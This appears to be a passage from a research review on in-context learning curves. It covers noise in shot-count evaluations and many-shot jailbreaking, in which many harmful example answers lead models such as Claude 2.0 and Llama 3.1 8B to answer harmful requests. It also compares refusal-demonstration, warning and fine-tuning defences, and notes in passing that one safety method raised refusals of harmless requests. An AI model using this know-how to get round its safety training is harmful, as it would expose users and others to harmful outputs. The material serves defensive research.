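The decline is still real despite these errors. Every example in such a prompt shows the required format, so a model that breaks the format more often is following its examples less closely. The same is true of Llama 3.3 70B if it did write more explanations after seeing five bare class names than after seeing none. A better parser recovers the model's correct answers, but it does not explain why more examples of a format made the model less likely to use it, which is the opposite of what the simple evidence law predicts.

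### What is left of the dip

After the correction, Llama 3.3 70B still scored 27 points lower with two examples than with none. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.57 to 0.69 with two examples and 0.86 to 0.94 with none, so the choice of 200 news items can't explain the gap.

The intervals don't account for the choice of examples, though. Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set for each count, ordered by class, so they can't separate the effect of having two examples from the effect of having those particular two. Even rearranging the same three examples changed accuracy on classification tasks by about 17 points in *OptiSeq* (2025). Llama 4 Scout's zigzag could come from sets that happened to help or hurt at each count. Dwivedi and Soni suggest instead that different examples activate different parts of the model, but they did not test this.

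Missing classes can explain at most part of the dip in Llama 3.3 70B's scores. A prompt with fewer than four examples can't show all four classes, and models may neglect the ones it leaves out. Llama 3.3 70B did worst with one to three examples, but it did worse with two than with one, and it stayed more than ten points below its zero-shot score with five and eight. Gemini Flash Lite and Llama 3.1 8B did best with two. Dwivedi and Soni report scores for each class only as averages over all counts, so they don't show whether scores fell most on the missing classes. Lin and Lee's early ascent, in which the first examples lead the model to retrieve the wrong skill, would also produce such a dip.

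Llama 3.1 8B's collapse with eight examples looks even less like a general effect. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the longer prompt overwhelmed the model, but the same model sorted bank customers' questions well with thousands of examples. They also don't report how often the parser failed to read the model's replies, so it may have failed on many of them.

An earlier study of the same task, *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), found no collapse. It drew new examples for every test item and averaged ten runs. The accuracy of LLaMA-30B rose from 37% with no examples to 83% with one, then stayed between 81% and 86% with up to eight. The model was different, but the result suggests that the rise from zero to one example is typical of the task and the collapse at eight is not.

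### Peaks that come from chance

Small tests can produce smaller peaks even when the parser works perfectly. If a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly and the test has *N* questions, then

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

At 90% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so a model's measured accuracy will often move two points up or down between one shot count and the next even if its true accuracy stays the same.

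Suppose that examples make no difference and a researcher tests eight shot counts, with independent noise in each score. Each count is equally likely to have the highest score. Six of the eight lie between the smallest and the largest, so the score peaks at an intermediate count three times in four. This happens less often if neighbouring scores have similar errors, for instance because each prompt extends the previous one.

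Chance produces apparent over-prompting even more easily when examples do help at first. If scores rise clearly over the first three counts and true performance then stays level over the remaining five, the highest score comes before the last count four times in five. The best of eight scores also tends to be too high. If true performance is the same at all eight counts and each score has a standard error of 2.1 points, the best score is on average three points above the true level, and the last score therefore averages three points below the best. Choosing the best count on one set of questions and measuring the fall on another would remove this bias.

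Some of the reported declines are small enough to be sampling error. Upasani and colleagues found a three-point fall on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even with all 448 questions in the main GPQA set, the standard error at 50% accuracy would be 2.4 points. Honda and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 86.3% with 8 examples to 82.3% with 400, but they used only 100 test problems, which gives a standard error of nearly four points.

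Chance can produce gains just as easily. For their main experiments, Honda and colleagues kept the eight reasoning tasks where a single run scored more than one point higher with 100 or 150 examples than with eight. Most of these tasks had 100 test questions, so a task could qualify with two more correct answers.

#### More sensitive comparisons

Testing the same questions at every example count reduces the noise, because questions that are hard at one count tend to be hard at the others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes a programming test with 164 problems on which two models each solve about half. If the models answered different problems, their scores would have to differ by 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. If they answer the same problems, 8 points are enough, and averaging many answers to each problem lowers this to 2 to 4 points. *Adding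 Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends comparing scores question by question.

In many-shot studies, the same methods might reveal small changes that weaker tests miss. Dwivedi and Soni found that GPT-4o-mini's five-point gain from eight examples was not significant (*p* = 0.12). Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give about the same *p*-value. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a difference on the same questions is about the same as that of a single score, here 2.5 points. The gain would then be twice its standard error, on the border of significance.

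Most tests of harmful answers use a model as the judge, which adds another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, varied choices such as the judge model and the wording of its prompt. In applications to safety and ideology, standard errors calculated without accounting for these choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The true uncertainty was therefore two to three times as large as it seemed. Adding questions to a test does not remove the uncertainty that comes from these choices.

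A judge that makes the same errors at every shot count moves the curve up or down without changing its shape. It can create a reversal only if its errors depend on the number of examples, as those of the AG News parser did. Studies of many-shot jailbreaking could check for this by having people rate a sample of answers at each shot count.

### Averages and single prompts

A smooth average can hide how much the score varies from prompt to prompt. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, drew 20 examples at random, put them in a random order and added them to the prompt one at a time, measuring accuracy after each. They repeated this for 20 orders of each of five sets, a total of 100 orderings for every combination of eight models and eight datasets. The models are now old and were small, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

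On average, most of the improvement came from the first eight examples, after which accuracy nearly levelled off. Min and colleagues also found little further gain beyond eight examples in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), whether the labels were correct or random. But in individual orderings, Schoch and Ji found that accuracy kept rising and falling sharply up to the twentieth example rather than levelling off, and the best number of examples could be anything from 1 to 20.

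A single example could also raise accuracy well above the zero-shot score or push it well below, depending on which example it was. Two studies that each use a different fixed example can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether one example helps, even if both were done correctly.

These jumps are not all noise, since the test questions stayed the same while the prompt changed. For someone who uses a single fixed prompt, they are real gains and losses. But they also show that one example set is weak evidence about how the number of examples affects performance in general. A curve from one set may peak at two examples only because the third was a bad one. A fall in the average over many sets is much better evidence that the number matters.

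A curve can also be flat because of which examples the researchers chose. Schoch and Ji prompted Llama 2 13B with six examples that had been associated with high accuracy across many orderings. Accuracy hardly changed with the order or number of these examples, but randomly chosen examples gave higher accuracy when the prompt contained two or more.

### Measures that bend in different places

The choice of measure can change a curve's shape even without noise. An example is the invented model from the discussion of safety training, whose power law has C = 6.9, α = 0.5 and no floor. The table shows three measures of the same behaviour if the model can only answer a request with one harmful word or one refusal.

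| Examples | Negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer | Harmful answers if the software picks at random by probability | Harmful answers if it always picks the likelier word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.90 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 4 | 3.45 | 3% | 0% |
| 16 | 1.73 | 18% | 0% |
| 64 | 0.86 | 42% | 0% |
| 256 | 0.43 | 65% | 100% |

The negative log-likelihood falls steadily, but the attack success rate stays near zero for the first few examples and then climbs, or jumps from 0% to 100% at about 100 examples. There is no change in the model at that point, though a tester who saw only the jump might look for one. Measurement could also explain the slow start in Claude 2.0's harmful answers.

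However, all three measures move in the same direction. For a single request, raising the probability of the harmful answer never lowers the success rate. The conversion can therefore create a threshold but not a reversal, so it can't explain why *PANDAS* found a peak in harmful answers at 64 examples. That peak must have come from noise, an error by the judge or a real change in the model.

Different measures averaged over the same questions can move in opposite directions as examples are added. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. With few examples, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on 90 questions and 0.01 on the other ten. With many examples, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 80 questions and 0.45 on the other 20. If it always picks the more likely option, its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, but the average probability of the right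 answer rises from 0.46 to 0.88, and the average negative log-likelihood improves from 1.07 to 0.17.

A fall in accuracy is therefore not enough to refute the simple evidence law. The law rules out a lasting fall in the probability of the demonstrated answer to any one question, but a curve averaged over many questions can fit the law even when some of those questions violate it. To test the law, researchers need to record the probability of the demonstrated answer for each question, as well as the accuracy.

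#### Studies that record both

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* does this for every number of examples from zero to the most that fit. A model computes a prediction at every position in its prompt, and its prediction for the tenth example's label depends only on the first nine examples and the tenth input, so the researchers got the whole curve from one pass through a long prompt. They averaged the curves over up to 500 random sets of examples.

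When Falcon models classified film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy levelled off quickly as examples were added, but the probability of the right label kept rising. Few of the later shifts in probability were large enough to change which label a model chose, so a researcher who plotted only accuracy might have concluded that the models had stopped learning.

Random labels lowered the probability that the Falcon models assigned to the correct label, as they had for Llama 2 70B, but only the 40-billion-parameter Falcon model lost much accuracy. With flipped labels, several models gave the flipped answer more often than chance. However, they assigned it a lower probability than they assigned to the true label in an ordinary prompt, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Measuring only accuracy would therefore hide the fact that these models had learned the flipped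 rule only in part.

Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy with calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its share of correct answers. On CB, a small dataset in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another, LLaMA-30B's accuracy peaked at 83.4% with three examples and fell to 79.6% with eight. Its average calibration error fell from 0.217 to 0.181 over the same range. The drop in accuracy may be noise, but the result shows that a model's confidence can become more reliable while its accuracy gets worse.

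In Anil and colleagues' tests of Claude 2.0, harmful answers became both more probable and more frequent, so the two measures agree for harmful examples. The main studies don't provide this comparison for the late declines on harmless tasks. Tang and colleagues report F1 scores. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues come closest, with one model whose translations grew slightly more similar to the expected text while fewer of them compiled. If the probability of the correct answer fell along with the score, the model was following its examples less. If the probability kept rising on average, the lower score would come from a minority of questions or from the way the software turns probabilities into text.

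### Declines that survive

Several declines are too large or too regular to be measurement errors. Tang and colleagues used two collections of software requirements, PROMISE and PURE. PURE has about seven times as many words as PROMISE, and larger tests have less noise, so noise should produce more false declines on PROMISE. But on the two-way task, they found over-prompting more evident on PURE. If they tested on a fifth of PURE's 6,118 labelled sentences, the standard error at 90% accuracy was 0.9 points. They also chose new examples for each sentence, so a single bad set can't have caused the decline.

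Noise would not explain why reversals depend on the kind of task. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, classification improved steadily with more examples while performance on some reasoning tasks fell. Gemini 1.5 Flash's decline in code translation was also too large to be chance.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately caused a decline in accuracy by repeating a single example. With eight different film reviews in the prompt, LLaMA-7B classified 95% of new reviews correctly, up from 74% with one. When the researchers repeated the same example instead, accuracy with eight copies fell to 61% in one arrangement but rose to 82% in another. Eight short reviews make a short prompt, so length is unlikely to have caused the decline. Repeating an example gives the model no new information about the task, but it can evidently reduce accuracy, at least in a small model from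 2023.

In newer models, an average can hide a decline. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both images and text. One task was to count the legs of animals in pictures, some of which showed an unusual number, such as a three-legged peacock. The examples included both ordinary and altered animals, and they averaged the results over ten sets of examples.

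With 16 examples, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gained 32.6 points on the altered pictures and lost 7.0 on the ordinary ones. The 235-billion-parameter version gained 29.4 and lost 6.3. Their overall scores rose by 20.7 and 18.1 points because most of the test pictures were altered. If fewer than about 18% of the pictures had been altered, the same changes would have lowered both overall scores and looked like over-prompting.

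Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on ordinary pictures to the models' unreliable counting. Without examples, a model can answer "two" for a normal peacock by giving the usual number of legs for a bird. The examples lead it to count the visible legs, which corrects many answers about altered animals but introduces mistakes where the usual number was right.

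## Whether examples add up like evidence

If the examples in a prompt are interchangeable evidence, their order should not affect the model's answer. For example, twenty refusals among 200 harmful answers should have the same effect at the start of the prompt as at the end. But if later text has more influence, or if each example acts like a small step of training, a single refusal near the end could undo much of the effect of the earlier examples. Researchers have added refusals and warnings to many-shot prompts mainly to defend models, but the results also help decide between these accounts.

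### What each account predicts

Suppose a prompt contains *h* harmful answers and *r* refusals. On the simplest evidence view,

log odds that the assistant is a harmful one = *b* + *h*·*s* − *r*·*t*

where *b* is the log of the prior odds, *s* is the evidence from each harmful answer and *t* is the evidence from each refusal. The formula has no term for position. It does allow one refusal to count for a lot, because an assistant that answers everything would almost never refuse, which makes *t* large. A powerful refusal is therefore compatible with this view, but a refusal whose power depends on where it stands is not.

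If each example acted like a small training step, its position would matter. Suppose each example moves the model a tenth of the way towards the behavior it shows. A refusal then has a weight of 10% if it comes last, 1.9% if 16 harmful answers follow it, and 0.3% if 32 do.

A Bayesian learner can also give more weight to recent examples if it allows that the assistant may change partway through the prompt. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a switch between a harmful and a harmless character before each exchange, and each answer is nine times as likely from one character as from the other. However many harmful answers the prompt contains, the odds that the harmful character is present at the next exchange can't exceed 99 to 1. Two refusals in a row bring those odds down to about even. An order effect would therefore count against the Bayesian scaling law, which treats all examples alike, but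 not against every version of the evidence view.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* tests a consequence of interchangeability. A model reads 50 coin flips and then generates more itself. The generated flips give the model no new information, so on average they should not change its predictions. Most of the models, all from 2023 or earlier, passed with 25 generated flips, but more failed with 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Occasional slips may partly explain the failures over long sequences, since a model with a 1% chance of a slip at each step has a 63% chance of at least one in 100 steps.

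On harmless tasks, as earlier tests showed, the order of the examples matters little for classification but more for reasoning.

### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

Anil and colleagues began many-shot attacks on Claude 2.0 with 20 of the model's own refusals to other harmful questions. When 205 harmful examples followed, the refusals reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. The study's main text gives this result for deceptive requests, but its appendix describes 256 questions from all categories, which fits better with the 59% average in the earlier tests.

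This small effect is about what we would expect if examples add up like interchangeable pieces of evidence. If each refusal cancels one harmful answer, 20 refusals reduce 205 harmful examples to the equivalent of 185. In the earlier tests, average success rose from 46% with 128 examples to 59% with 205, so a reduction to 185 should lower it by about three points. The measured drop was seven points, which is not clearly different from three given the sampling error. We would also expect a small effect if later text has more influence, because the refusals came first.

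Written warnings worked far better. Anil and colleagues placed one before the attack and a similar one after the final request, and the attack's success rate fell to 2%. It also stayed low for shorter attacks. Unlike the refusals, this defence stated a rule instead of showing examples, and part of it came at the end. The researchers did not test the two warnings separately, so it is unclear how much their position mattered. They also left open whether the warnings make a model less useful on harmless requests.

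The content of the refusals matters too. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested three small models against a different attack, which does not depend on large numbers of examples. General refusals lowered the attack's average success rate from 53.4% to 40.6%, but raised it on one model. Four refusals of the same kind of attack brought the average below 10%, although they came before the request. A Bayesian learner could behave like this, because refusals that match the request are better evidence about how to treat it.

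#### A single refusal

The clearest evidence on position comes from *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (May 2026). Chen, Zhang and colleagues added one fixed example to the prompt, a harmful question with a short refusal. They tried it at the start of the harmful examples, in the middle, and at the end, after the request the attacker wanted answered. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, for two public collections of harmful requests and for attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation.

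| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Escalating, HarmBench | Escalating, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 |
| Start | 58.0 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
| Middle | 42.5 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 63.0 |
| End | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The study lists these as results with 32 harmful examples, though elsewhere it gives 63.5% as the model's peak, at 64 examples.

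Moving the refusal from the start to the middle lowered success by a further 15 to 18 points in all four columns. The two prompts contained the same examples in a different order, so the difference can't be explained by treating the examples as interchangeable evidence. It could arise if each example acts like a small training step, or if the model acts like a Bayesian learner that expects the assistant's behavior to change.

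The much larger effect of placing the refusal at the end is harder to interpret, because this changed more than the order of the examples. The refusal now came after the attacker's request, immediately before the model's response. A cleaner test of recency would put the refusal last among the examples but still before the request.

The model must have taken the earlier request into account when deciding whether to refuse, rather than just repeating the refusal it had read. When the same refusal followed harmless questions in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B solved 77.8% of school word problems, compared with 78.1% without the refusal. Its rate of refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 9.0% to 9.2%.

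The refusal at the end also worked on larger models, though the attack was already weaker on them. The attack's success rate fell from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On DeepSeek-V3, it stayed at or below 2.5% with up to 256 harmful examples, compared with 12.1% without the defence. The four main models all ended up between 3.5% and 4.5%, however vulnerable they had been, so some of the remaining successes may be errors by the automatic judge.

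### Training and role labels

Unlike a late refusal, training against the attack can change how much a model learns from harmful examples wherever they appear in the prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened most of their curves with this training. They also tried removing the special markers that distinguish user text from assistant text. The content of the harmful examples stayed the same, but only makeshift labels attributed them to an assistant.

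Without fine-tuning, stripping cut the rate of inappropriate answers from 21–44% to 1% or less on the three sets of harmful requests, but only from 96% to 73% on insults. With both fine-tuning and stripping, the rate was 2% or less on every set.

These results suggest that an example influences the model more when the model treats it as its own earlier answer. This fits the evidence view, because a conversation quoted by a user is weaker evidence of how the assistant behaves. But Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B is simply too weak to interpret unfamiliar labels. In Anil and colleagues' tests on Claude 2.0, changing the labels shifted the curve's intercept but left its slope about the same.

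Anil and colleagues also replaced the user and assistant labels in ordinary conversations with unrelated words and recorded the model's internal activity at those words. Over the first few exchanges, this activity came to resemble the activity at the real labels, because the model had inferred who was speaking from the pattern of the conversation.

The fine-tuning did little harm to the model's other behavior. The model could still learn a harmless number task from examples, and its score on a standard conversation test did not change significantly (7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85 before). It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In long harmless conversations, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the original model's answers better in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's better in 22%. Ackerman and Panickssery attributed this to a change of style, since neither model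 gave inappropriate answers.

Other kinds of safety training had clearer drawbacks. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the better of two such methods cut the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 25.0%, but it raised refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 28% on one test.

### Harmful examples as small training steps

Chen, Zhang and colleagues based their defence on the idea that harmful examples act on a model much as fine-tuning would. They supported part of this account by measuring the model's internal activity at the end of a harmful request that followed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples. They plotted this activity on two axes fitted to capture the main differences between harmful and harmless prompts given without examples. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activity moved step by step from the harmful region, which is associated with refusal,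 to the harmless one as the number of examples increased.

The link to fine-tuning is an inference. In simplified form, their formula is

activity with examples ≈ activity without examples − (η/*n*)·(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)

where *g*ᵢ describes how a training step on example *i* would change the activity and η is the step size. To get this formula, they define the activity with examples as that of a model which has taken such a step. The mathematics then shows where the step would lead, but not that the model takes it. A direct test would fine-tune the model on the same examples and check whether its activity moves in the same direction.

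The formula also fits their results poorly. Because it averages over the examples, adding more of the same kind should not move the activity further unless η grows. It also gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, so it can't explain why the refusal worked better in the middle than at the start. They describe another version in which each token of the prompt changes the model's effective weights in turn. That version could depend on order, but they did not derive the position effect from it.

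Their explanation of the defence also conflicts with how models such as Llama and Qwen work. They propose that the final refusal pulls the activity at the request back towards the region of refusal. But in these models, the activity at each token depends only on the text up to that token, so a refusal that comes after the request can't change the activity there. It can only affect what the model computes later, including its answer. They also suggest that one refusal outweighs many harmful answers because it causes a much larger step, but they infer this from the success of the defence rather than from measuring the steps.

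*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts in general, not just those with many examples, make a model's activity less similar to the pattern that accompanies refusal. This drift away from refusal could therefore be a sign that an attack has worked, whatever its method.

To show that a pattern of activity causes refusal, researchers have to add or remove it and see whether the answers change. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a version of Llama 3 8B trained to spread refusal over several patterns. Several of these patterns could each make the model refuse on their own, and removing all ten identified patterns raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. A plot with two axes could miss much of what determines whether such a model refuses.

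### How examples combine inside a model

Researchers have traced the effect of individual examples in more detail on harmless tasks. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Earlier work found that a small set of heads carries a function vector, a compact summary of the task the examples show. Erasing these heads' output stops the model from learning from its examples. Adding the vector to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

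Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how the examples in a prompt combine to form this vector. Their tasks included naming a country's capital and putting verbs into the past tense. To find the contribution of a single example, they blocked the final token's attention to all the others. They then fitted the vector for the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

*v* ≈ *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

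The fitted vectors closely matched the actual ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. When the researchers put the fitted vectors into prompts without examples, the vectors reproduced most of the originals' effect on the answers.

The examples' contributions add up, but with unequal weights. With ordinary examples, the heads gave more attention to later ones. This recency bias weakened when the examples could also attend to one another, most clearly in prompts with ten examples.

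The weights also depended on what the other examples left unclear. If a word looks the same before and after a change of capitals, the example could show a task of changing capitals or of copying the word. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two-thirds of the examples were ambiguous in this way. On one past-tense task, the clear examples received 32% of the attention when examples could not attend to one another and 61% when they could. In their tests, the vectors worked better mainly because the heads' attention shifted toward better examples. Changes in the information the heads took from each example helped less consistently.

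A similar mechanism could explain how a single refusal outweighs many harmful answers. A head's attention weights add up to one, so its output is closer to an average than to a total. Among 32 harmful answers, a refusal with the same attention score as the others would get 3% of the weight. If its score were 3 points higher than theirs, it would get 39%. With 200 harmful answers, that higher-scoring refusal would get 9%. But Wang and colleagues studied only harmless tasks, mostly with 3 to 10 examples, so it is unknown whether refusals attract attention in this way.

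#### From averages to power laws

Anil and colleagues used a similar idea to explain how power laws might arise. They started from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word.

In their simplified model, the early layers gather the information in each example at its last token. One head then attends equally to all these tokens and averages what it finds, and the remaining layers turn the average into an answer. With randomly chosen examples, the average differs from its long-run value by an amount that shrinks as 1/√*n*. These differences are as likely to push the probability of the answer up as down, so to a first approximation their effects cancel out. What remains depends on the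 square of the difference, and therefore shrinks as 1/*n*:

P(*n*) ≈ P(∞) + *c*/*n*

If *c* is −2, for instance, then after ten examples the probability is 20 percentage points below its final value, and after 100 it is two points below. The head's attention to the start of the text could produce a term of the same form, because that attention also fades as examples are added.

This derivation shows that a power law can arise without a special mechanism for harmful answers, but it leaves much of the data unexplained. It normally gives an exponent of 1 for every model, while Anil and colleagues found larger exponents in larger models. The order of the examples also has no effect on an equal average, whereas Wang and colleagues measured heads that were sensitive to it.

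The derivation does not fix the sign of *c* either. The answer becomes more likely with more examples if *c* is negative, as in many-shot jailbreaking, and slightly less likely with each example if *c* is positive. The derivation could therefore account for a decline on a harmless task, but at this level of approximation it could not account for a rise followed by a fall. Anil and colleagues left testing these mechanisms to future work.

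### One process or two similar curves

No study has yet shown the same internal process at work in both harmless and harmful cases. Researchers measured how examples combine using harmless tasks, and measured drift away from refusal using attacks. Results in both cases follow a power law, but this shows only that their curves have a similar shape.

The steering experiment by Bigelow and colleagues comes closest to a direct test because it intervened inside the model. Examples and steering combined in the same way for a psychopathic persona and for sentiment labels with switched meanings. But the researchers computed a separate steering direction for each behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the same components produced both behaviours. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models. The researchers leave open how a model carries out the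 updating that their formula describes.

Some failed experiments offer weak evidence that many-shot attacks share machinery with the model's normal use of its prompt. Before settling on fine-tuning, Ackerman and Panickssery tried to block the attacks by adding various directions to the model's activations. Every version was either too weak to help or disrupted normal use of the prompt along with the attack. Shared machinery would explain this result, but so would a crude intervention that damages everything. Their fine-tuning did separate harmful learning from harmless learning, though perhaps only in a late step that determines whether the model follows the examples.

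A better test would be to run a many-shot attack while erasing the output of the attention heads that carry function vectors for harmless tasks. As a control, researchers could repeat the attack while erasing the output of the same number of other heads. If harmful examples lost their effect only in the first case, learning from harmful examples and learning from harmless ones would share at least those heads. If the attack worked as well as before, the two would depend on different heads, even if their curves were similar.
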